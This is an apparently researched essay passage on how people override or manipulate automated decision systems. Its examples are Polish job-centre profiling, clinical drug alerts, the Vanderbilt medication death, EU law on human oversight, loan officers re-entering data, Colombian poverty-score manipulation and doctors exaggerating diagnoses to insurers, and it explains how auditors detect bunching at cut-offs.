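Poland let job-centre staff override a scoring system but made doing so unattractive in several ways. From 2014 to 2019, local job centres used the system to sort unemployed people into three groups. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) reconstructs the system from internal ministry documents. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, had obtained some of these documents after an administrative court ruled that the formula was public information.

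The ministry wanted more control over a small budget. In 2011 fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people received any active help, such as training or a subsidised job. About 90% belonged to at least one group that the law prioritised, so local officials had to choose among them, and profiling was meant to make those choices uniform.

The system used 24 questions. Software filled in eight answers from existing records, including age, gender, education and length of unemployment. A caseworker filled in the other 16 during an interview by ticking options on a fixed list. The software gave each answer, or combination of answers, between 0 and 8 points, with more points if it rated the person as harder to employ. The points counted towards one of two variables, "distance from the labour market" or "readiness to enter or return to the labour market". The software then added up the points,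 multiplied the totals by coefficients and compared the results with fixed cut-offs to recommend a profile.

| Profile | Whom it was for | Help available | Share of the unemployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | People rated easiest to employ | Job placement, and selected other services if justified | 2% |
| II | People rated in between | The widest range, including training and subsidised work, with sanctions for not cooperating | 65% |
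| III | People rated hardest to employ | Optional or outsourced programmes that few job centres offered | 33% |

The shares Niklas reports in *Profiling the unemployed* differ from what the ministry had planned. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found that the ministry had used pilot data to adjust the formula so that about 20% of people would fall into profile I, 60% into profile II and 20% into profile III, and later changed the target to 15%, 70% and 15%. But Parliament's statute called for help "appropriate" to each person's needs. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, concluded that the ministry had fitted the formula to prior assumptions rather than to the results of analysis, and that the data about unemployed people were unreliable.

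A caseworker who thought a profile was wrong therefore had a good reason to override it, and the software allowed this if the caseworker chose another profile and typed a justification. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2018) reports that caseworkers changed the profile in 0.58% of cases, which is usually described as just under once in a hundred times. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, citing a later study, give the rate as "below 4 per cent". The gap may reflect different periods.

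Although the override rate was low, nearly half of the caseworkers (49.3%) had used the override at least once. Both figures are possible because in 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per caseworker. At a 0.58% override rate, a caseworker who profiled all 234 would change one or two profiles. Many caseworkers knew how to override the system, but hardly any did so regularly.

Staff did not think the computer was usually right, even though they rarely overrode it. In a government evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed, according to *Poland*, by the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory, since single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up in profile III.

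Lack of time is a better explanation. In one understaffed office, caseworkers saw 60 to 70 people a day for about seven minutes each. The national average in December 2014 was 5.2 minutes, and in 2015, 69% of interviews lasted no more than four minutes, which left about 15 seconds for each required question. Writing a justification would have taken up much of an interview.

Staff also avoided overrides out of fear. AlgorithmWatch reports that they worried about repercussions from supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision. The software added to this worry by warning them that it recorded every change of profile. The EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. Accepting the computer's answer, even a wrong one, required no justification and drew no attention.

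In the ministry's guidance, the override was also partly a defence against the applicant. The training manual allowed caseworkers to change a profile when they sensed a mismatch between an unemployed person's attitude and answers. Officials feared that people would lie to get services, and the ministry advised caseworkers to hide the list of possible answers from applicants. Applicants had no way to ask for an override themselves, since nobody could appeal against a profile.

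### Whether the caseworkers steered the answers

Caseworkers who avoided the override could still influence the result through the 16 answers they entered. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that some did, although their interviews cannot show how often. In *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (2022), they attribute the low override rate partly to "invisible discretionary practices" of working around the system without openly correcting it. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur also report that caseworkers sometimes used data entry to influence the result.

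Much of the discretion came from questions that did not fit people's lives. One question asked what made it hard for the person to take up work, but none of its 22 answers was homelessness or a criminal record. For a homeless applicant, one caseworker said she ticked "too much competition" if she thought the main difficulty was the lack of an address, or "lack of job search skills and self-presentation" if it was hygiene. Another looked for a related problem on the list, such as poor health. A third approach was to make sure the person ended up in profile III whatever the score.

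Caseworkers are steering when they decide on profile III beforehand. Ticking the nearest available answer is different, because the caseworker is trying to describe the applicant in the only terms the form provides and may not know or care which profile results. Some of what looks like steering was only explanation. When an experienced caseworker told the researchers that she had to steer the conversation about what people would do to improve their chances, she was describing how hard the question was to understand.

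Steering the answers did not always help the applicant. Profile III closed off most programmes, so a caseworker who reserved it for homeless people shut them out, perhaps believing that nothing on offer would help. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) reports that staff in other offices adjusted the profile to meet the unemployed person's expectations. Either way, the software recorded the ticked box. An override would have put the caseworker's reason on file, where a supervisor could disagree with it. Because the ministry made overrides conspicuous, some caseworkers probably steered the answers instead, which the ministry could not see.

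The system ended for a different reason. In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament, not the minister, should have specified which personal data profiling could use. The government abolished the scoring system in 2019.

### Alerts that doctors dismiss

Hospital doctors, by contrast, often override drug safety alerts. When a doctor orders a drug electronically, the software compares the order with the patient's record and may display an alert about an allergy, a high dose or a dangerous combination. The doctor can usually dismiss the alert and continue, sometimes after choosing a reason from a list. In a review of 23 studies, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), Poly and colleagues found average override rates between 46% and 96%. An earlier review by van der Sijs and colleagues in 2006 found almost the same range, 49% to 96%.

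A high override rate does not by itself show carelessness. Designers of alerts tend to include remote risks because a missed warning may harm a patient, while an unnecessary one takes only a few seconds to dismiss. Over many alerts, those seconds add up. Suppose 5 alerts in every 100 concern a real danger. A doctor who dismisses all 100 without reading them will be right 95 times, and will have little reason to slow down until one of the other five causes harm. Clinicians call this alert fatigue. Poly and colleagues also found that the share of overrides which reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%, so the dismissed warnings were mostly useless at some hospitals but not at others.

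Override rates in Polish job centres and in hospitals are not directly comparable, since a caseworker was replacing a decision and a doctor is dismissing advice. The effort also differs. The caseworker had to write a justification that the ministry might inspect, while the doctor may need only a click. People leave wrong decisions in place when an override takes a lot of effort, and they stop considering whether the system is right when it takes almost none. An auditor cannot detect either problem from the override rate alone and would need to look at a sample of cases, including some in which nobody used the override.

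### The override at Vanderbilt

In December 2017 a patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center died after a nurse used an override to take the wrong drug from a dispensing cabinet. These cabinets normally release only drugs that a doctor has ordered for the patient and a pharmacist has checked. The override exists because a nurse in an emergency may not be able to wait for the pharmacist.

Inspectors from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the US federal agency that oversees hospitals receiving public insurance money, investigated in 2018 and reported the following sequence of events.

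1. A doctor ordered Versed, a brand of the sedative midazolam, for a 75-year-old woman who was anxious about a scan. A pharmacist approved the order.
2. The nurse, RaDonda Vaught, looked for the drug in the patient's list on the cabinet and did not find it. She was searching by brand name, and the cabinet used generic names.
3. She switched to the override, which let her search drugs that nobody had ordered for this patient. She typed "VE" and chose the first result, vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing.
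4. Vecuronium comes as a powder, whereas midazolam is a liquid. Vaught read the mixing instructions on the vial but did not check the name on the front.
5. She injected the drug and left, and nobody monitored the patient. Staff found her unresponsive about half an hour later. She died the next day.

Vaught admitted giving the wrong drug, but she and the prosecutors disagreed about how much she was to blame. Prosecutors argued that she had ignored a series of warnings, including one on the vial's cap that the drug was a paralysing agent. Vaught told the state nursing board in 2021 that nurses at the hospital used overrides every day. Her defence said the hospital had told staff to use them to get round delays while it was replacing its electronic records system. The federal inspectors also found that the hospital had no adequate policy on monitoring patients after such a drug.

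In March 2022 a jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, but acquitted her of the more serious charge of reckless homicide. The judge sentenced her to three years' probation. The hospital faced no criminal charge. Nursing organisations objected that the prosecution would discourage nurses from reporting errors.

Vaught's account of daily overrides matters, even if it does not excuse her, because a nurse who has to override the cabinet for routine supplies cannot treat the override as a sign that something unusual is happening. She needed only one sedative, which a pharmacist had already approved, but the override opened the search to other drugs and removed the check that would have excluded vecuronium. An override limited to the patient's approved drugs, with a search that recognised brand names, would have let her reach midazolam. Hospitals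 cannot simply remove the wider override, because they still need it in real emergencies.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

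Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a bank could try to evade it by having an employee press "accept" on every refusal and claiming that a person had decided. European data protection authorities state in their guidelines, quoted in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), that an organisation cannot escape the article by "fabricating human involvement" and that oversight must be more than "a token gesture". According to the consultation document, however, nobody has yet fully defined what makes intervention meaningful.

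The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a related evasion in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked the agency to explain her score. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that it merely supplied scores to lenders, who made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, Article 22 of the GDPR would not have covered SCHUFA, because it did not decide on the loan, and the bank that did decide would have lacked the information to explain the score.

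The judgment focuses on what the person in the loop actually does. On that reasoning, an organisation whose staff accept the computer's answer almost every time has a weak claim that people are making the decisions. The test is hard to apply, though, because "strongly" has no numerical threshold. A high agreement rate could also come from staff who check carefully and find few mistakes.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 adds that organisations using such a system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them support. These duties cover the override control and the authority to use it well, but they set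 no minimum time for a decision and do not expressly protect an employee who overrides the system against a manager's wishes. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) argues that both laws fall short on the quality of human oversight.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

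Many everyday systems will not come under Article 14 even then. The Act's introductory text excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, such as an ordinary till and probably the Polish scoring formula. Article 22 of the GDPR has no such limit, because it refers to automated processing of personal data, however simple the program.

### Green's objection, and some replies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that these policies can do harm. Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Some restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, others emphasised human discretion, and a smaller group required "meaningful" oversight without defining it. He found little evidence to support any of these approaches. He reads most research as suggesting that people are poor judges of when an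 algorithm is wrong.

He then argues that promising human oversight can help a flawed algorithm get adopted, even when nobody has bad intentions. Critics object that the algorithm makes mistakes or ignores relevant facts, and the agency replies that a human will make the final decision. This reassures the public, and the agency adopts the algorithm. If the human cannot in fact correct its mistakes, the objection was sound, but it has lost its force. When something goes wrong, the agency can also blame the employee who failed to intervene.

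Green's main example is a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court. Eric Loomis had challenged the use of COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, in his sentencing. The court allowed judges to consider the program's scores if they kept their discretion, and upheld his sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so a score that must not change any is useless. If the court doubted the program's accuracy, it should have examined the program more closely.

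His example of misplaced blame comes from Detroit, where police arrested a man after a facial recognition system matched him to the wrong person. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the companies that supplied the technology also blamed the investigators. But the chief also said the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators made a bad mistake, but they had not chosen to give the department a tool that nearly always produced the wrong name. Vaught's supporters made much the same complaint about the hospital.

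One reply is that Green puts too much weight on the limits of human judgement and too little on working conditions. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, observes that earlier research concentrated on the cognitive reasons why people rely too heavily on automated systems. Her study of the Polish job centres identifies other influences, which she groups under policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Managers and designers chose the four-minute interviews and the on-screen warning, and could have chosen differently. However, nobody tested whether the same caseworkers would have used the override well with twenty minutes and a supportive manager, so the Polish evidence explains why they seldom intervened but does not show that more intervention would have improved the results. Experiments that check people's decisions against a known outcome are better suited to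 that question.

Green accepts that better design could help, such as asking people to reach a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's answer, which has improved results in some experiments. He doubts that training can solve the rest of the problem, for a reason Lisanne Bainbridge gave in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). An organisation installs a machine because it does the job better than its employees, then asks those employees to check it. This objection is strong when the system predicts something, such as reoffending, that the judge has no better way to predict. It applies less to the dented refrigerator, because the manager has seen the damaged door and doesn't need to be better than the till at setting prices.

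Green would also answer that if a system leaves out something relevant, the agency should add it or stop using the system. Poland's ministry could have put homelessness on its list of obstacles to work. But adding factors, like adding exceptions to a rule, helps only with omissions that somebody has noticed. Courts could realistically stop using a sentencing program, since they managed without one for centuries. A shop is unlikely to abandon its till because of one refrigerator, so until someone rewrites the rule, the customer needs a person who can set it aside.

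Johann Laux (2023), whose proposal the EDPS summarises, accepts Green's distrust and would design oversight on the assumption that the overseers may be biased, careless or too close to the organisation. He suggests rotating them, having several people decide together, allowing those affected to go to court, and testing how well the oversight works and publishing the results. The organisation would also have to justify using the system in the first place.

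Green's alternative, which he calls institutional oversight, is close to this. An agency would have to justify the algorithm in writing and produce evidence that the human oversight works, then win public approval before using either. He does not want governments simply to remove the human and let the algorithm decide, so he disagrees with supporters of human oversight mostly about what an agency must prove beforehand. Under his proposal, the Polish ministry would have had to publish its formula before the first interview and show that a caseworker with a few minutes for each person could recognise a wrong profile and would dare to change it.

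## Changing what the system is told

A caseworker in a Polish job centre who did not dare to change a profile could still choose the answers that produced it. The same is possible wherever a system relies on someone to enter the facts. The designers have fixed the rule and its cut-off, so that person changes an input instead and runs the rule again. If the answer is still no, they can change another input.

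Changing the input works only if the person knows which inputs matter, or can find out by experiment, and if nobody checks the entry before the decision takes effect. Loan officers, interviewers and doctors can often do it because the system gets its facts about the case from them, whereas a motorist cannot change what a speed camera records.

### Four kinds of alteration

The clerk who enters a dented refrigerator as "used" is choosing another category. US doctors did the same in the early 1980s, when Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, would not pay for routine mammograms. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Doctors in Study Back Lying to Aid HMO Patients*, many claimed a diagnosis of fibrocystic disease (a benign breast condition) or something similar to get the scans covered.

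The documented cases from shops are milder. For *Workarounds in Retail Work Systems* (2019), van de Weerd, Vollers and colleagues interviewed and observed 12 team managers in four stores of a Dutch supermarket chain and listed 29 workarounds. They then asked other team managers, through a Facebook group, which of these they used. Of the 292 who replied, 163 said they picked a random category when they sent a question to the helpdesk, because none of the categories fitted. The Polish questionnaire, which had no option for homelessness, had the same problem.

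None of the 29 workarounds changed a price or a discount. However, the study covered a staff intranet used for tasks such as scheduling, food safety checks and shift reports, not the tills, so the list is poor evidence that clerks rarely reclassify goods.

Someone re-entering a figure can change it by exactly as much as the cut-off requires, for example by replacing a debt of €23,000 with one of €10,000. But the new figure is a specific false claim, which a bank statement could expose.

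A slanted judgement is harder to expose, because no document shows the right answer. In *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms*, Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015) studied six Swiss banks that rated small firms partly on their accounts and partly on seven questions about the quality of the management and the outlook for the business. The loan officer answered each question on a scale from below to above average. A second employee, the credit officer, had to approve more than three-quarters of the 10,568 ratings.

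Loan officers proposed higher ratings when a credit officer was going to check them. The credit officers expected this and reversed part of the increase. More experienced loan officers inflated the components of the rating that a credit officer could least easily observe. The check seems to have encouraged some inflation, and a loan officer who rated a client honestly may have had the rating lowered anyway. The comparison was not an experiment, though. Whether a rating needed approval depended on the officer's rank and on how much the bank stood to lose, so checked and unchecked ratings differed in other ways too.

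Staff can leave a field blank instead of entering something false. If a loan officer omits a customer's car loan, the system calculates as if the debt did not exist. The omission needs no paperwork, unlike adding income, which needs a payslip to support it.

### Loan officers and the second attempt

*Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) studies a large European bank whose loan officers could not override its lending software. It covers all 242,011 consumer loan applications the bank handled between May 2008 and June 2010. The bank used only "hard" information, meaning recorded facts such as income and age, and ignored the officer's impression of the customer. Software turned these facts into a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst) and rejected every application rated worse than the cut-off. The officer could then change the inputs and request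 another rating. Berg and colleagues call each request a scoring trial.

The rating combined five scores. One came from SCHUFA, the credit agency in the European court case. Three others came from personal details such as age and sex, and from any account or loan the customer already had with the bank. Officers could do little about those four. The fifth was a financial score, which the software calculated from the income, costs, assets and debts that the officer typed in. If *s*₁ to *s*₅ are the scores and α is a constant, the model's estimate of the probability that the customer would default, or fail to repay, was

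1 / (1 + exp(α + *s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃ + *s*₄ + *s*₅))

Raising any of the five scores lowers this probability and can improve the rating. An officer could therefore make up for a customer's poor credit history by raising the financial score.

The bank gave officers good reason to try. Their bonus, worth up to a quarter of their fixed salary, depended on the volume and terms of the loans they made but not on whether customers repaid. The fee for a successful application was about 20 times the extra fee for a rating one notch better, so officers gained far more from getting an application past the cut-off than from improving its rating further. The bank also ranked officers against one another at least once a week. It later checked documents for a random sample of loans, but its official records kept only the last trial. Most officers did not know that one little-used risk management system stored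 every trial, and Berg and colleagues took their data from that system.

The system recorded the following trials for a single application on 4 May 2009, when the cut-off was 11. The customer wanted to borrow €4,000.

| Trial | Time | Liabilities | Monthly income | Rating | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4:03:24 pm | €23,000 | €1,900 | 12 | Software rejects |
| 2 | 4:14:28 pm | €23,000 | €1,950 | 12 | Software rejects |
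| 3 | 4:15:00 pm | €10,000 | €1,950 | 11 | Passes, but officer rejects |
| 4 | 4:15:31 pm | €19,000 | €1,950 | 12 | Software rejects |
| 5 | 4:16:23 pm | €10,000 | €1,950 | 11 | Loan accepted |

The financial score relied mainly on two ratios: assets divided by liabilities, and income minus costs, divided by liabilities. Reducing liabilities to €10,000 therefore more than doubled both ratios, whereas an extra €50 of income had not been enough for approval. The officer then entered liabilities of €19,000, got another rejection and went back to €10,000. The last four trials took less than two minutes. It is very unlikely that the officer was correcting a typing error.

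Officers ran 442,255 trials in total, an average of 1.83 per application. Many of the extra trials must have been innocent, since people mistype figures and customers remember debts late. To separate the effect of the cut-off from ordinary mistakes, Berg and colleagues used a change in the bank's policy. On 1 January 2009, management tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 because it was worried about the economy after the financial crisis, but it left the officers' sales targets unchanged. An application rated 12, 13 or 14 would have passed in December but failed in January.

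| Rating at first trial | Average trials, cut-off at 14 | Average trials, cut-off at 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| 11 | 1.81 | 1.93 |
| 12 | 1.93 | 2.76 |
| 13 | 2.04 | 2.68 |
| 14 | 2.09 | 2.58 |
| 15 | 3.23 | 2.73 |

The jump in trials moved with the cut-off. More complicated finances among customers with a rating of 12 would not explain this, because officers would have needed just as many corrections for them in 2008. Officers also made fewer attempts on applications that started at 15, presumably because these were now four notches from passing instead of one. After Berg and colleagues allowed for differences between customers, loans and officers, applications that failed the first trial had roughly 30% more trials than those that passed. About 16% of the applications that failed at first had passed by the last trial. Their financial scores rose noticeably, while the scores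 that officers could not easily influence hardly moved.

Officers may have run extra trials near the cut-off honestly, because they took more care when a customer's loan was at stake. Berg and colleagues reasoned that honest corrections would leave no systematic link between the number of trials and later defaults, whereas manipulation would make borrowers look safer than they were. They counted defaults within 12 months of the loan.

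| Loans compared | One or two trials | More than two trials |
|---|---|---|
| All loans, cut-off at 14 | 2.16% | 3.33% |
| Loans with a final rating of 14, cut-off at 14 | 7.09% | 12.15% |
| All loans, cut-off at 11 | 2.28% | 3.67% |
| Loans with a final rating of 11, cut-off at 11 | 7.83% | 10.11% |

Within individual rating classes, the difference was statistically significant only at the cut-off. This is strong evidence against the innocent explanation, because customers with muddled paperwork would appear in every class. Across all loans, an increase from one trial to 2.63 (one standard deviation) was associated with a rise of 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points in the default rate, which averaged 2.49%. Loans were also more likely to default if the officer had rushed the trials or lowered the figures entered for the customer's debts and costs between them. The first rating helped predict default,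 but the change between the first rating and the last did not.

In the published version, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) estimate that the officers' incentives reduced the bank's return on equity, its profit relative to shareholders' capital, by 1.5 percentage points. They found manipulation by many loan officers, and more of it by low performers towards the end of the year.

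The study had no comparison group of officers who lent on their own judgement, so it does not show that the bank should have trusted that judgement. Officers who were free to decide for themselves, but on the same bonus, might have approved even worse loans. About 88% of the loans that reached a rating of 14 after more than two trials did not default in the first year, so not every altered application was a bad loan. The bank no longer let officers make the lending decision, but they still had discretion over the data they entered, and their bonus rewarded them for using it.

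### A poverty score after officials learned the formula

In Colombia, the people who supplied the data worked for local politicians. In the 1990s the government introduced a survey, the Census of the Poor, to decide who should receive social benefits. Municipalities interviewed households door to door, and a computer program from the central government turned the answers about housing, utilities, education and family circumstances into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families who scored 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) examined the records of about 18 million people in urban areas from 1994 to 2003.

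Some time after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, the number of families fell abruptly just above a score of 47, and the drop grew larger over the following years. Camacho and Conover found no clear drop there before 1998, but they did find more interviews around mayoral elections, when many people thought an interview was enough to qualify. They describe that timing as strategic but not necessarily corrupt.

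When Camacho and Conover recalculated each score from the recorded answers, the result usually matched the score on file, so whoever lowered the scores had mostly changed the answers instead of typing over the total. Some officials seem to have found one set of answers that worked and used it repeatedly. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day. They came from different neighbourhoods but had the same schooling, earnings and possessions, the same survey supervisor and data entry clerk, and the same score of 31. Camacho and Conover identified about 415,000 people across the country with suspiciously similar answers, and 97% of them had scores below 47. In a national household survey from 1993, before anybody had a reason to cheat, the share below 47 was about half.

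Camacho and Conover's explanation is that benefits can win votes, which matter more to politicians in close races. They measured competition as 1 minus the winner's lead over the runner-up, as a share of all votes. In the six months before a mayoral election, the drop at 47 was larger in municipalities where the previous election had been closer, by 0.18 standard deviations for each standard deviation of competition. They found no such link in the same months of the year before the election, which makes it less likely that competitive municipalities just kept worse records. Mayors could not serve consecutive terms, so the votes would have helped their parties or their own later campaigns. Municipalities with more community organisations and newspaper readers had slightly smaller drops, but they call this evidence only suggestive.

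Colombia's 1999 recession does not explain the drop at the threshold of 47, because a recession would not lower scores only that far. The drop was also absent when Camacho and Conover calculated the same score from a 2003 household survey. The formula itself does not explain it either, since the distribution of scores across its roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers has no jump at 47. Camacho and Conover also found no evidence that municipalities had moved on to poorer neighbourhoods over time. They roughly estimate that about three million people had their scores changed, in a country of about 40 million.

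For the second census, which began in 2003, the government wrote a new questionnaire and kept the formula secret. Secrecy makes it harder for an official to work out which answer to change, but also for an honest applicant to show that the formula gave the wrong result.

### Counting the cases just past the cut-off

Economists call a pile-up of cases on the favourable side of a threshold "bunching". An auditor can look for it using only a list of final scores, by comparing the number of cases just past the cut-off with the number expected from a smooth distribution.

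Suppose a lender accepts applications with a score of 60 or more and has these counts (the numbers are invented):

| Score | Expected | Observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 110 | 110 | 0 |
| 56 | 108 | 108 | 0 |
| 57 | 106 | 106 | 0 |
| 58 | 104 | 84 | −20 |
| 59 | 102 | 62 | −40 |
| **60 (cut-off)** | 100 | 150 | +50 |
| 61 | 98 | 108 | +10 |
| 62 | 96 | 96 | 0 |
| 63 | 94 | 94 | 0 |
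| 64 | 92 | 92 | 0 |

The calculation has four steps.

1. Set aside the scores close to the cut-off, here 58 to 61, where any manipulation would show.
2. Fit a smooth line to the other counts. Here the count falls by 2 for each point, so the expected count at a score of *s* is 220 − 2*s*.
3. Extend the line across the gap and subtract the expected counts from the observed ones.
4. Add up the excess just past the cut-off. Here it is 50 + 10 = 60.

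The 60 extra applications at scores of 60 and 61 match the 60 missing at 58 and 59, which suggests that somebody moved about 60 applications over the cutoff. They would make up 23% of the 258 applications at 60 and 61. Some variation in the counts is normal. If the expected count is 100, chance will often produce a difference of about 10, the square root of 100. An excess of 10 would mean little, but an excess of 50 would be very hard to explain by chance.

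The bunching method assumes that the counts would have been smooth if nobody had altered anything. That assumption fails if, for example, applicants round their incomes to the nearest thousand and the cut-off is a round number. This is why Camacho and Conover had to check the combinations of answers. It can also miss the crudest manipulation. The 45,000 people with a score of 31 were too far below Colombia's threshold to add to the pile-up at 47.

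An organisation that keeps every version of an entry can use the simpler test of comparing the first version with the last. Berg and colleagues found no jump at the cut-off in ratings from first trials, which fits the idea that officers began with the figures they had and altered them only after a rejection.

Bunching does not show whether the moved cases deserved to pass. Suppose that the lender's form counts a shared debt twice when a married couple applies, and that clerks who notice the mistake enter the debt once, moving 60 sound applications across the cutoff. Suppose instead that the clerks hide 60 real debts to earn commission. The table would be exactly the same in both cases. It also does not show which 60 of the 258 applications were altered, or who altered them. Similarly, when teachers raise exam marks that are just short of a pass, the resulting pile-up does not show whether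 the pupils were better off later.

An auditor needs evidence from outside the score to tell which of the two explanations is right. Berg and colleagues had repayment records, but Camacho and Conover had no comparable evidence about the people whose scores fell. They accepted that if those people were truly in need, the manipulation increased welfare and the score was a poor measure of poverty.

In *Welfare Eligibility Manipulation*, McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2024) studied a programme in the country of Georgia that pays cash to poor households according to a similar score. The payment drops sharply for scores above 65,000. Households' initial scores were distributed smoothly around that threshold, but their final scores bunched just below it. Between the two scores, a household could ask for a new assessment. About 10% of households just below the threshold did so, compared with about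 30% of those just above it. At the second interview, households that had requested it reported fewer farm animals, which they could sell or hide, but no less land or property.

McConnell and Millán-Quijano also had data on household incomes. Households in the sample lived on roughly $100 a month, and those that responded to the threshold were somewhat poorer than the rest and more often rural. The researchers conclude that need drove the manipulation. They estimate that it added at least 25% to the initial spending on this group. However, they measure manipulation by requests for a new assessment, and some of those requests may have come from households whose first score was wrong.

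### Doctors who exaggerate for their patients

Some people who alter inputs say openly that the case deserved to pass. American health insurers decide whether to pay for a treatment largely from what the doctor reports, so a doctor who thinks a refusal is wrong can report a more serious condition than the patient has. The doctor in one of Alter's examples who gave a false diagnosis code to get a patient's blood test covered was not unusual.

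Freeman, Rathore and colleagues (1999), in *Lying for patients*, posted a questionnaire to internists, who are specialists in adult medicine, in eight American cities. They described six patients and asked 169 doctors whether they would deceive an insurer to get each one's treatment approved. The share willing to do so was:

- 57.7% for coronary bypass surgery
- 56.2% for surgery to restore blood flow in an artery
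- 47.5% for intravenous pain relief and nutrition
- 34.8% for a screening mammogram
- 32.1% for an urgent psychiatric referral
- 2.5% for cosmetic surgery on the nose

The doctors were much more willing to lie when the patient was seriously ill, and hardly any would lie for a cosmetic operation, so they were not indifferent to the truth. Self-interest is a poor explanation, because internists don't perform bypass surgery or earn the fee for it. But the patients were imaginary, and doctors may be more willing to endorse a lie on a questionnaire than to tell one on an insurance form.

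*Physician manipulation of reimbursement rules for patients*, by Wynia and colleagues (2000), reports a 1998 postal survey sent to a random national sample of 1,124 practising doctors, 720 of whom replied. Of these, 39% said that in the past year they had "sometimes" or more often used at least one of three tactics to get patients care the doctors thought necessary. Relias Media's *Study: MDs misrepresent symptoms for payment* gives the figure for each tactic: 28% had exaggerated the severity of a patient's condition, 24% had changed the official diagnosis, and 10% had recorded signs or symptoms that the patient did not have. Doctors may have preferred exaggerating severity to inventing symptoms because a severity rating leaves some room for opinion.

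Compared with the other doctors, those who used these tactics had 3.7 times the odds of believing that "gaming the system" was necessary for good care, and 2.4 times the odds of having had patients ask them to deceive an insurer. They were also more likely to feel short of time during appointments. A later analysis of the same 720 replies, *Impact of Managed Care on Physicians' Decisions to Manipulate Reimbursement Rules*, concluded that such pressures influenced doctors directly and that manipulation did not only reflect their personal values.

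Fear of prosecution for fraud made no measurable difference to whether doctors in the survey exaggerated. The survey cannot show whether threats work, because doctors who exaggerate have more reason to fear prosecution, and that could hide a deterrent effect on the others.

A legitimate way to challenge the refusal may matter more than the threat of punishment. In 1999, researchers gave 700 prospective jurors in Philadelphia a description of a patient whose insurer had refused either bypass surgery or a scan for back pain. The jurors could choose to accept the decision, appeal it or misrepresent the facts. UChicago Medicine's *Study shows public support for doctors who deceive insurers* reports that 26% of them approved of deception, compared with 11% of doctors given the same cases. The doctors' figure is far below the 57.7% in Freeman's bypass case. The two surveys used different questions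 and a different mix of patients, so the option to appeal may explain only part of the gap. Freeman and colleagues recommended broader appeals procedures, as Apgar notes in *Tips from Other Journals*.

Doctors still lack confidence in appeals, and insurers have begun to automate prior authorisation, the approval that a doctor must get before giving certain treatments. The American Medical Association (AMA), a professional body for doctors, reported in *How AI is leading to more prior authorization denials* (2025) that 61% of doctors surveyed feared that insurers' use of unregulated AI was increasing refusals. Insurers then pledged that a qualified clinician would review every refusal made on medical grounds. When the AMA surveyed 1,000 doctors about the pledge, only 24% said that appropriately qualified clinicians consistently reviewed these refusals. Doctors can also argue a case directly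 with an insurer's representative in a "peer-to-peer" discussion, but only 16% said that the representative was suitably qualified, according to Medical Economics' *Prior auth reform* (2026).

The AMA campaigns for changes to prior authorisation, and its figures measure doctors' opinions of insurers, not how often doctors exaggerate. The 39% in Wynia's survey is from 1998, and the share may have changed since. But a doctor who expects an unqualified reviewer, or no reviewer at all, has less reason to appeal honestly and more reason to exaggerate the patient's illness on the first form.

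## Changing the equipment instead of the data

A doctor can exaggerate an illness on an insurance form because the insurer relies on the doctor's description. Other systems get their inputs from a sensor, such as a barcode scanner, a switch on a machine door or a recorder connected to a truck's engine, so people can't type in false information. But a sensor detects only one physical sign of a situation, and people can often change that sign without changing the situation.

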